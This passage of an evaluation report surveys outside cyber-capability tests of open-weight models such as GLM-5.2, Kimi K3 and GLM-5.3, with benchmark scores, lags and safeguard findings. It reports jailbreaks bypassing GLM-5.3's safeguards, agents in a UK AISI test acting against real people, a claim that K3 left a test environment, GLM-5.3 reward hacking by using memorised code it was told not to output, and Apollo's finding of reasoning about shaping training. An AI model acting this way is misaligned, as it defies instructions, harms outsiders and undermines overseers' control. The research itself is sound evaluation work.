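| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | Over 10 years | 8 |

The full suite has 96 tasks, but UK AISI used the 70 that allowed comparisons with older models. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models from four months earlier. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

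The second kind of test used cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. UK AISI describes one in detail, "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for cyber even at its release. The best closed models nearly completed the attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

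UK AISI summarises the gap for the two models as 4 to 7 months. That fits GLM-5.2, whose gap was four months on the narrow tasks and nearly seven on the ranges. It seems to understate the gap for V4 Pro, which must have been more than seven months on the ranges. The institute treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and because a model that stalls may lack either a hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. The ranges also have no active defenders, so they are easier to attack than a well-protected network.

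The two governments used different tasks, but both found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on short hacking problems. UK AISI also found GLM-5.2 ahead of V4 Pro in both kinds of test, which supports the ranking that CAISI had based partly on an estimated score. CAISI's one-week test was therefore roughly right that V4 Pro was well short of the best closed models. But its "8 months" figure, if read as a cyber estimate, puts V4 Pro further behind on short hacking tasks than the British results indicate.

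Lower prices could make up for some of the weakness. At list prices, a full-length run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. As with Kimi K2 Thinking, though, repeated runs help only on tasks that a model sometimes completes, and V4 Pro's average run ended well short of the later stages.

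UK AISI says its setup probably understates the open-weight models' capabilities slightly, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but not consistently enough to lower its score much.

A gap in months can also give a false sense of how close two models are, because it measures the age of the closed model that an open-weight model has just matched. GLM-5.2 matched a model from February 2026, but in April Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen. The institute says its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

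UK AISI's post is undated. It was most likely published on 17 July 2026, the same day as CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, and the lags below assume that date. The post mentions that Kimi K3's weights were still due at the end of July, so the true lags are at most about two weeks longer.

| Release | Tester | Published | Lag | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 24 April 2026 | CAISI | 1 May | 7 days (1 week) | Single-hazard |
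| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 24 April 2026 | UK AISI | 17 July | 84 days (12 weeks) | Single-hazard |
| GLM-5.2, 16 June 2026 | CAISI | 17 July | 31 days (4 weeks 3 days) | Single-hazard |
| GLM-5.2, 16 June 2026 | UK AISI | 17 July | 31 days (4 weeks 3 days) | Single-hazard |

All four results came out before the developer replaced the model, unlike CAISI's 2025 results on DeepSeek. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August. DeepSeek released an updated V4 Pro at about the same time, first through its API and then as weights (Willison, 2026, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*). The V4 Pro tests described here cover only the April preview.

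### Government tests that stayed unpublished

UK AISI calls the July post its first public analysis of how far open-weight models trail in cyber, but its earlier estimate of 6 to 10 months came from internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. The institute still has not named those models. They could include DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, which all came out in that period. Even the newest model tested was at least 290 days old by 17 July 2026.

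The missing names also weaken UK AISI's main finding, that the gap has narrowed to 4 to 7 months. The finding compares two named models with an unnamed group, so readers can't check whether the earlier tests used the same tasks and token limits. The new range also overlaps with the earlier one.

CAISI also has unpublished results, though how many is less clear. Its charts for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 draw on 35 models, but the score tables in those two reports cover only seven between them. CAISI also tested the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, but those results appear only as a comparison in the GLM-5.2 report.

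Some of CAISI's silence may not have been its own choice. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited press reports that someone had blocked CAISI from publishing model assessments, and asked for the justification. Khanna also cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on Chinese censorship and propaganda. The V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 reports contain no such findings, although the Kimi K2 Thinking report did. One CAISI head lost the post in April after four days, and the next resigned in July after three months.

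The letter is much weaker evidence than UK AISI's own account of its 2025 tests. It relies on news reports and does not identify the blocked assessments, which may have been of closed American models.

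## Kimi K3, tested before its weights were released

On 23 July 2026, six days after its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI published results on another Chinese model, Kimi K3, this time jointly with UK AISI and before the public could download the weights. Moonshot AI had made the model available on its website, apps and API on 16 July, and its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), promised the weights by 27 July. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, records their release on that day, and Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, gives the same date.

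The outside hazard results therefore came 7 days after the service launched and 4 days before the weights were released. No earlier flagship from the six developers is known to have had such results before its weights were public.

### Who could use four days' notice

Only Moonshot could have delayed the release, and there is no public sign that the test results affected its plans. The results gave Moonshot little reason to wait, since K3 was well behind the best closed models. The agencies did find that K3's safeguards failed to stop it from attempting exploit development and network attacks. Moonshot could have strengthened those safeguards, but UK AISI notes that people who have a model's weights can often easily reverse its refusal training.

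The warning was more useful to companies that host the model, because they can screen requests and close accounts. Seven were already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, on the day the weights were released. It is unknown whether any of them acted on the results.

Defenders could not fix much in four days, and attackers had already been able to use K3 through Moonshot's service since 16 July. The results seem to have influenced the later argument about open weights more than they helped defenders. A newsletter article, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, cites them as a sign that alarm over open-weight models may exceed the threat.

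### How far K3 got in building exploits

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two tests. The table combines the results of those tests with the more exact ExploitBench scores reported by The Decoder.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks with the most severe outcome, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
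| The Last Ones, average step reached, of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 on average |
| The Last Ones, completed runs, of 10 | 1 | Not given | 6 and 7 for the best two |

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and gives them the patch for each, so it measures how well they can exploit flaws that the developer has already fixed rather than whether they can discover new ones. It criticizes many earlier benchmarks for counting a crash as success, because most of the difficulty comes after the crash. It sorts its 16 flags into five tiers.

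| Tier | What the model must demonstrate | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Its input reaches the faulty code | 2 |
| Triggering | The flawed version misbehaves and the fixed version doesn't | 3 |
| Engine-specific control | It can manipulate memory inside V8's protective sandbox | 4 |
| General control | It can locate, read and change memory outside the sandbox | 5 |
| Takeover | It can redirect the program and finally run any code it likes | 2 |

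A program checks every flag. For example, to test whether a model can read memory, the program stores a random number that the exploit must retrieve, so a guess or a prepared answer fails. The model can submit as many attempts as its turns allow and keeps each flag it captures.

This design explains how K3 could score 32% without fully exploiting a single flaw. If all 16 flags apply to every flaw and count equally, a model that triggered a crash with each of the 41 flaws but got no further would score 5/16, or 31%. K3 may have reached a similar total by missing some of those easier flags and capturing a few harder ones.

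The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. K3 achieved it on none of the 41 tasks, but may still be able to do so occasionally. A model with a 7% success rate would fail all 41 about one time in twenty. Even that rate would be far below the leading group's, which is nearly half.

K3's score of zero would have been ordinary for a publicly available model two months earlier. Lee and Brumley tested eight such models in May, and seven never achieved code execution. The eighth, GPT-5.5, did so on one flaw, and only when it ran in its developer's own command-line tool. Mythos Preview, which was not public, succeeded on 18 of the 41 flaws.

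The text of the joint assessment does not name the models behind its US averages. A commenter on the technology forum Hacker News (2026) said they were GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. That is hard to reconcile with the ExploitBench scores CAISI had published for those two models six days earlier, 40.7% and 57.2%, which are well below the US average of 76.2%. The comparison group probably included newer models.

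### A simulated corporate network

UK AISI had also used "The Last Ones", a simulated network, to test GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. According to TechInformed, its 32 steps start with exploring the network and exploiting web applications, continue with stealing credentials and moving between machines, and end with compromising the company's software-building system and extracting data. Later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so reaching step 17 is probably less than half the work.

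If K3's average of 17 steps includes its one completed run, the other nine runs averaged about 15. In an earlier UK AISI test, summarised in AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, and Mythos Preview averaged 22 and completed 3 of 10 runs. K3's average was therefore about level with that of Opus 4.6, a closed model released five months earlier.

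One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10% and the runs are independent, seven runs would give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success. Independence is easier to defend here than for K2 Thinking's time horizon, because every run attacks the same network. Many attackers could afford repeated runs. At Moonshot's list prices, a run that reaches the limit of 100 million tokens costs $30 or more, depending on how much of the text is new.

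However, repeated attempts would be much harder against a defended network. The simulation has no defenders or defensive software, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. In a real company, a detected first attempt might lead the security team to close the entry point before a second. The simulation's designers also built in a path for an attacker to find, and a real network may not have one.

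The agencies judged that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

### Why the agencies called the work preliminary

The agencies ran only a selection of cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They do not explain further, but timing was one constraint. They tested K3 before Moonshot released the weights, and developers could not run the model themselves until then, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted at launch.

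CAISI therefore probably couldn't run K3 on its own cloud servers, as it had run V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The agencies would have had to rely on another company's servers, as METR did with K2 Thinking, and that may be unacceptable for private tasks. Testing before the weights are public gives earlier results but can limit the tests evaluators run.

K3's size makes it hard to run even for testers who have the weights. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, its files take up 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more AI processors.

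The second limitation is that K3's overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone. The agencies calculated it with the method based on item response theory that CAISI had used for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, but the other models' scores draw on more tasks from more areas of hacking. K3's score therefore measures only exploit development, and doesn't include its results on The Last Ones. The agencies give it a wider confidence interval to reflect this, but an interval based on 41 similar tasks can't show whether K3 is much better or worse at, say, web exploitation or cryptography.

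The assessment is also short. CAISI devoted 21 pages to GLM-5.2 but only one web page to K3. That page covers a single hazard, cyber, and adds a brief finding on safeguards.

### The August update and the missing follow-up

The agencies updated the page on 12 August without saying what they had changed. The main results appear to be the same. Comments on Hacker News (2026) from the days after publication quote the original text, and the 0 of 41, the 17 and 28.5 steps, the single completed run and both limitations above match the updated page. The update came 16 days after the weights were released, but the page still describes the work as preliminary and reports no further tests.

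In its July analysis of open-weight models, UK AISI said it intended to test K3 more fully once the weights were out, on the same basis as GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. That would have added the institute's narrow hacking tasks and its other simulated networks. AISI's list of posts included no such evaluation by 25 November, 121 days after the weights came out.

On 28 July, the day after Moonshot released K3's weights, UK AISI found that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes the behaviour to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and says that the institute stopped all related evaluations. Stopping them may have delayed AISI's work on K3, but nothing published connects the two, and AISI may equally have tested K3 and not published the results.

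### Tests by private companies

Irregular, the security company that also tested GLM-5.3, ran K3 on hardware it chose. Its paper, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, is undated but was online by 19 August. If Irregular used the public weights, the paper came out 11 to 34 days after K3 became available as a service and 0 to 23 days after the weights were released.

Irregular tested K3 on three sets of tasks. K3 did well on the first, which covers separate technical skills such as cryptographic attacks and memory corruption. The second, CyScenarioBench, consists of attacks in several stages. K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of its challenges in Irregular's tests; GLM-5.2 had solved none. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, and closed models began to succeed only in early 2026. On the third set, open-ended research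 into flaws in real systems, K3 made progress but had no confirmed success.

The testing described in the post counts as a single-hazard test. The post gives no success rates, so readers can't tell whether K3 solved one CyScenarioBench challenge or several.

According to RANE (2026), the security company Frontier Security announced on 5 August that K3 had left a test environment. This was 20 days after K3 became available as a service and 9 days after its weights were released. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that UK AISI, whose free software Frontier Security had used, said the company had offered no evidence and blamed the company's configuration.

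### Did the government tests understate K3?

A commenter on Hacker News argued that UK AISI's tests fail to bring out the full capabilities of unusual models. K3 uses a lot of tokens, so it may have reached the limit of 100 million per run on The Last Ones while still making progress. The limit is also tighter than it sounds, because an AI agent rereads the record of its work at each step, and UK AISI counts the reread text even when the host has stored it and charges little for it. The commenter estimated that 100 million tokens counted this way equal about 5 million in other evaluations.

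Some evidence supports this. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 took an average of 83 turns per task on a benchmark of office work, compared with 67 for Claude Fable 5 and 50 for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI had said that its setup probably slightly understated the capabilities of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by UK AISI researchers, found that larger token budgets substantially improved results in several fields, including cybersecurity.

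Another commenter replied that the comparison remains fair because every leading model benefits from more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues also recommend comparing models at equal budgets. Results under the token limit are therefore a reasonable basis for ranking K3 below the best US models, but a poor basis for estimating its maximum capability, because an attacker who runs K3 privately can let it continue for as long as the computing budget lasts.

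The token limit can't easily explain the ExploitBench result, because Lee and Brumley's benchmark limits turns, to 300, but not tokens. A turn limit could also lower the score of a model that needs many turns, but Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 flaws within the same limit.

Moonshot's announcement describes a different risk, that K3's output can become highly unstable if the software running it doesn't pass back all of its earlier reasoning. The joint assessment doesn't say whether the agencies' software did so. In the long runs McFadyen and colleagues describe, the software replaces earlier turns with a summary once the record grows too long. If the agencies did the same, it might have caused problems for K3, but probably not severe ones, because Moonshot used a similar technique on a web-browsing benchmark and K3 scored 91.2 with it and 90.4 without.

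The commenter ranked K3's hacking ability above Opus 4.8's and cited a test in which a GLM model did better than UK AISI's ranking implied. The linked post, *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026), dates from April and discusses GLM 5.1, an earlier model than the one UK AISI tested. In CAISI's test on ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%, about six points above K3. Irregular, using a separate setup, also placed K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 and behind the strongest closed models. These tests likely understate K3's ability somewhat, but probably not enough to change that order.

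K3 may be weaker at hacking than its general ability suggests. It came within a point of GPT-5.6 Sol on one of Moonshot's coding benchmarks, so its low exploit scores need explaining. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot trained K3 largely on answers from Anthropic's Claude models, as a US official has alleged. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain few examples of advanced hacking. This explanation fits the scores, but the test results can't confirm the allegation it depends on.

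## GLM-5.3, the release tested by the most outside bodies

Six outside bodies published results on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 17 September and 30 October 2026, more than for any other release in the record. CAISI was first, followed by Anthropic, Apollo Research, Epoch AI, Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute. All but Apollo examined how well the model could attack computer systems. No published test of its chemical or biological abilities was found.

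Z.ai launched the model on 14 August and released the weights on 28 August, as NIST confirms. Axios reported on launch day that Z.ai was giving access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. Any tester outside that group would have had to wait for the weights, so the lag from 28 August is probably the better measure of how fast the testers worked.

| Outside body | Published | Lag from service date | Lag from weights date | Subject |
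|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 17 September | 34 days (4 weeks 6 days) | 20 days (2 weeks 6 days) | Cyber |
| Anthropic | 29 September | 46 days (6 weeks 4 days) | 32 days (4 weeks 4 days) | Cyber, safeguards |
| Apollo Research | 15 October | 62 days (8 weeks 6 days) | 48 days (6 weeks 6 days) | Reasoning about training |
| Epoch AI | 16 October | 63 days (9 weeks) | 49 days (7 weeks) | Cyber index |
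| Irregular | By 29 October | At most 76 days (10 weeks 6 days) | At most 62 days (8 weeks 6 days) | Cyber, obedience to instructions |
| Japan's institute | 30 October | 77 days (11 weeks) | 63 days (9 weeks) | Cyber |
| Epoch AI | 30 October | 77 days (11 weeks) | 63 days (9 weeks) | Cyber, attacks on Firefox |

Unlike the Kimi K3 results, all of these results came out after the weights, so none could have changed the release. Based on CAISI's testing, GLM-5.3 counts as tested within four weeks only if the count starts from the date the weights came out.

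### CAISI's assessment

CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and estimated that it trailed the leading US systems by around four months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). On ExploitBench, which covers 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, CAISI gave the model about 9.8 points out of 16, or 61%. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% in CAISI's July test, and Kimi K3 32% in the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI. CAISI let GLM-5.3 attempt each flaw three times and counted the best result. If the earlier models had fewer attempts, the extra attempts explain part of the rise, but hardly all of it.

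The assessment was also narrower than the July report that NIST published on GLM-5.2, since its title limits it to cyber capabilities.

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. On its model page, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text. Z.ai adds that the model's cyber ability grew faster than the company expected. The growth was at least partly deliberate, since Axios reports that Z.ai had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments.

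GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2 and was released 59 days later. In that time, more training turned a model that could not fully exploit any of the 41 flaws into one that could exploit several. CAISI's July scores for GLM-5.2 were accurate for the model as Z.ai shipped it, but they gave little idea of how capable someone with the same weights, good training data and enough computing power could make it.

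### Anthropic tests a competitor

Anthropic published its analysis 12 days after CAISI's. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that the model could build complete working exploits without human help. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to do this. AsiaOne reports that GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. If each model had a few hundred attempts, the two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

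The comparison is probably with Mythos Preview, which Fasano and colleagues discuss, rather than the newer Mythos 5. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 is well behind Mythos 5 at building exploits.

Fasano and colleagues also tested safeguards. Simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. These rates measure refusal, so the analysis's single-hazard grade is based only on the exploit results.

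Anthropic has an interest in this result. It sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and it gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders because it expected such abilities to spread. A finding that a Chinese company has released similar abilities with weak safeguards supports that policy. But announcing that a free model nearly matches one of its own could also hurt Anthropic's sales.

Other testers' results mostly agree with Anthropic's on GLM-5.3's ability. CAISI estimated that the model was four months behind the best closed models. Since it launched in August, that puts it level with the best closed models of about April, when Mythos Preview appeared. The two models' ExploitBench scores are also close. CAISI gave GLM-5.3 about 9.8 points, while The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports 9.55 for Mythos Preview working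 alone and 9.90 with occasional human hints.

The match is weaker for complete takeovers. With hints, Mythos Preview reached the highest tier on 21 of the 41 flaws, while GLM-5.3 reached it on 8 in the test by Japan's institute. That test allowed only one attempt per flaw, which probably explains some of the difference.

GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks, which supports the finding on safeguards. But stronger safeguards would have slowed casual misuse more than determined misuse, since people who run the weights themselves can remove the safeguards.

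Fasano and colleagues conclude that the weak safeguards significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, but acknowledge that defenders can benefit too. According to Axios, the model-sharing company Hugging Face said it used the previous model, GLM-5.2, to investigate a breach after the guardrails on leading US models blocked its requests. Nobody has measured whether the weak safeguards help attackers or defenders more.

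### Four months behind, or six to seven

Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated a longer lag for GLM-5.3 than CAISI had. The estimate uses Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, a cybersecurity version of the group's general capabilities index. GLM-5.3 ranked first among open-weight models, at the level the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. The index adds a comparison with closed models but does not give GLM-5.3 a new task, so this report does not count it as a separate test.

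Epoch AI places GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of January or February 2026, if the lag is counted back from the August launch. That seems low, because CAISI and UK AISI had both found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6, a February model, on short hacking problems, and GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's exploit score.

The sudden jump in closed models' cyber ability in April could be part of the explanation. A model that scored slightly below Mythos Preview would be matched to an older model instead, so a small difference in score could add two months to the estimated gap. The mix of tasks also affects the estimate, as it did when UK AISI estimated a gap of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

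The two estimates are also some evidence against the suspicion that CAISI exaggerates the American lead. In the spring, CAISI's figure for the general gap was twice Epoch AI's, but for GLM-5.3's cyber ability CAISI gave the smaller of the two estimates. General and cyber ability are different subjects, but a body that consistently inflated the gap would be unlikely to give the smaller figure.

### Irregular's multi-stage attacks

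Irregular's report was public by 29 October, when AsiaOne covered it, and Pogorelec's article appeared a day later. Irregular tested the official weights on 13 scenarios from CyScenarioBench, which it had also used for Kimi K3. The scenarios draw on real incidents, and the model has to choose a route, coordinate steps and recover when an approach fails.

GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, it used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, built alternative connections through the simulated networks and coordinated work across several machines. It also wrote and fixed its own scripts. Among closed models, Irregular had seen this progression begin with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

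GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 scenarios in a separate assessment. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few scenarios, but the two sets were not identical and may have differed in difficulty. GLM-5.3's three successes are also scenarios it completed "at least once", a generous standard that shows it can complete such an attack but not that it does so reliably.

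Irregular's most useful addition was examining how the model reached correct answers. In another test, the researchers inserted flaws into open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. An AI-assisted review of the records found that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that remembers the original code can notice what the testers changed, but this would not help much with a real program, where the flaw is part of the original code.

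Cutting off internet access does not solve the problem, because the memory is stored in the model's weights. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so this behaviour may distort absolute scores more than rankings.

In a third test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code reproduced from memory. The model repeatedly did so, word for word, and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular interprets this as reward hacking, which means getting the desired result by breaking a rule that the task depends on. The test measured how well the model followed instructions, not its ability to deceive an overseer, so it does not count toward the scheming domain.

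### Japan's first score and second score

Japan's AI Safety Institute almost reported that GLM-5.3 was much worse at hacking than its predecessor. According to 日本時事新聞, the model averaged 0.61 points out of 16 when the institute first ran ExploitBench, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 scored points on only nine of the 41 tasks.

The institute checked the records and found that on 32 tasks GLM-5.3 had never used the tool that submits an exploit for grading, so anything it built for them could not score. The records also contained the model's reasoning for only 6.4% of exchanges. The institute then changed three settings in the software around the model so that it sent earlier reasoning back with each new message, included the reasoning it received in the model's context, and explicitly turned on reasoning mode.

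| Measure | First run | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, average score of 16 | 0.61 | 8.34 |
| GLM-5.2, average score of 16 | 2.80 | 3.37 |
| GLM-5.3, uses of the grading tool | 19 | 181 |

The institute changed all three settings at once, so it could not say how much each contributed. The episode shows how easily a tester can miss most of a model's ability. The first score was implausible enough to prompt a check, but a faulty setup that only halved the score might have gone unnoticed, and GLM-5.3 would still have looked like a modest improvement on GLM-5.2.

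The British and American agencies did not say whether their software passed earlier reasoning back to Kimi K3, and the episode also makes that omission more important.

After the changes, GLM-5.3 reached the highest tier on eight flaws, and on seven of them it could run arbitrary code. GLM-5.2 reached that tier on none and Opus 4.8 on one. GLM-5.3 also gained at least some control inside V8 on 31 flaws, compared with five for GLM-5.2 and 19 for Opus 4.8. The institute did not rerun Opus 4.8 with new settings, and that model's score of 5.22 points, or about 33%, was below the 38% that CAISI had measured.

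The whole run for GLM-5.3 cost an estimated $679, or about $17 per flaw, and took 74 hours. GLM-5.3 used more tokens on average than Opus 4.8 to reach the first tier, but its token prices were lower, so it cost $3.70, compared with $7.26 for Opus 4.8.

The institute listed several limits. It ran V8 alone, without the other protections in a real browser, so taking control there is not the same as taking over someone's computer. The flaws were already public, and GLM-5.3 may have seen fixes, analyses or exploits in training. The grading confirms what an exploit achieved, but not that it used the intended flaw. The institute also warned that a low score would not prove a lack of ability.

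This was the institute's second report in a month. On 2 October, it had concluded from tests of GLM-5.2 that advanced exploit-building had spread to open-weight models only to a limited degree. By then, GLM-5.3 had been out for 49 days, and CAISI had published its results on it 15 days earlier. The institute doubted that this was still true, so it retested within four weeks and found that its conclusion no longer held.

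The institute also suggested that security teams use such results after a release to help decide which known flaws to fix first. Teams rank flaws by severity and by evidence that attackers are using them, and the institute proposes adding what AI models have managed to do with each flaw. It has not tested whether this improves the ranking.

### Attacks on current versions of Firefox

On the same day, Epoch AI published an experiment that deals with two of the Japanese institute's limits. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 attack Firefox through the patch gap, the time between a developer publishing a fix in its source code and users receiving the update. During that time, an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw it repairs.

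The model compromised six recent Firefox releases. A user could have lost files, saved passwords and login cookies just by loading a malicious page. Ament and colleagues put the computing cost at $1,000.

The result is closer to real harm than an exploit for V8 alone because the target was a browser that people use, but it does not show that GLM-5.3 could do the same to Chrome. GLM-5.3 is also less likely to have succeeded by recalling its training data, at least for any flaws whose fixes Mozilla, Firefox's developer, published after Z.ai had finished training the model. But GLM-5.3 could use the fixes to locate the flaws, so the experiment does not show that it could discover such flaws without help.

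This may be the easiest of the late results to act on, because browser makers can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

### Did outsiders confirm Z.ai's scores?

They did for ExploitBench. Z.ai reported 54.4%, and the outside scores fall on both sides of it.

| Tester | Attempts per flaw | GLM-5.3's score | Points of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Three, flags combined | 54.4% | 8.70 |
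| CAISI | Three, best one counted | About 61% | About 9.8 |
| Japan's institute | One | 52.1% | 8.34 |

Z.ai describes its three attempts as "revisions", which seems to mean repeated runs. Combining the flags from three runs gives a score at least as high as counting only the best run, so CAISI's higher score suggests that Z.ai did not exaggerate. Z.ai probably took its published scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 24.4% and 32.2%, from the joint British and American test, since they match that test's scores to one decimal place.

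The other headline figure was 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of whether a model can find flaws in code and confirm that they are real. Baptista and Chen noted at launch that nobody had independently verified Z.ai's results, and no outside CyberGym score for GLM-5.3 has turned up since. Z.ai gave Mythos 5 a score of 83.8%, which led to headlines about GLM-5.3 passing its Western rivals. The test has 1,507 tasks and Z.ai ran each once, so GLM-5.3's lead is about ten tasks. The standard error of its score alone is about 0.9 points, larger than the 0.7-point lead.

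CyberGym also separates models poorly. All eight models in Z.ai's table scored between 77% and 85%, and GLM-5.2 was within a point of Opus 4.8, which did far better on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3's tie with Mythos 5 on CyberGym is therefore weak evidence that it is as dangerous as Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, Z.ai reported a much lower score for GLM-5.3 (54.4%) than for Mythos 5 (78.0%).

Z.ai's third cyber benchmark, ExploitGym, has 869 tasks. GLM-5.3 solved 105 with two hours per task and 130 with six, while Mythos 5 solved 181 and 247. Z.ai adjusted the time for each model's typical speed, so GLM-5.3 could write almost three times as much as the slower Kimi K3 in the same time. K3 solved 36 tasks with two hours and 70 with six. In six hours it could write about as much as GLM-5.3 could in two, and on that comparison GLM-5.3 led by 105 to 70, a much smaller gap than 105 to 36. No outside body appears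 to have repeated this test either.

### Testing by partners that Z.ai chose

Z.ai had outside help testing the model. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and six security groups, among them Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Together they reported 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS.

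This work does not count as outside testing here because Z.ai selected the partners, took part in the work and announced the results. Meta's unnamed experts did not count for Llama 3.1 for the same reason. If the work did count, GLM-5.3's first lag would be zero days from the service date and minus 14 days from the weights date, and it would join Kimi K3 as a flagship with outside results before its weights were public. The announcement gives a total but omits how many attempts it took, how many reported flaws proved false and how much the human experts contributed.

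Reports differ on which model found the flaws and how severe they were. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* credits GLM-5.3 with finding them, while Axios credits Z.ai's GLM models in general. Axios reports more than 1,000 critical or high-severity flaws, while news.baeke.info (2026) gives 1,097 of medium to high severity.

The partners' work could still be good evidence of ability, because finding new flaws in major software is arguably harder to fake than a result on ExploitBench, which starts from flaws that someone has already found. But outsiders can check very little of that work so far. Z.ai had disclosed 53 of the 2,436 flaws (about 2%) in its public ledger, and the rest were under embargo. Embargoes are normal while developers prepare fixes, and as they end, others will be able to confirm or dispute the total.

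The two-week delay would have been long enough for a fully independent test, since UK AISI and CAISI took seven days to publish preliminary results on Kimi K3. No outside body published anything on GLM-5.3 in those two weeks, and it is unknown whether any asked Z.ai for access.

### Autonomy, scheming and biology

The overlap between the cyber tests was useful. The scores from Z.ai and CAISI give readers more reason to trust the Japanese institute's second result over its first. Irregular and Epoch AI also used different kinds of attack. The other three domains received much less attention.

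The only relevant outside work on scheming is Apollo Research's *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026). Apollo, a safety lab that studies deception by AI models, found that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will shape later models. Training strengthens the behaviour it rewards, so a model that understood this could choose its answers to protect its current goals from change. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. The paper reports a tendency and does not measure how successfully GLM-5.3 could resist training or mislead its overseers, so it does not make the model's coverage multi-hazard.

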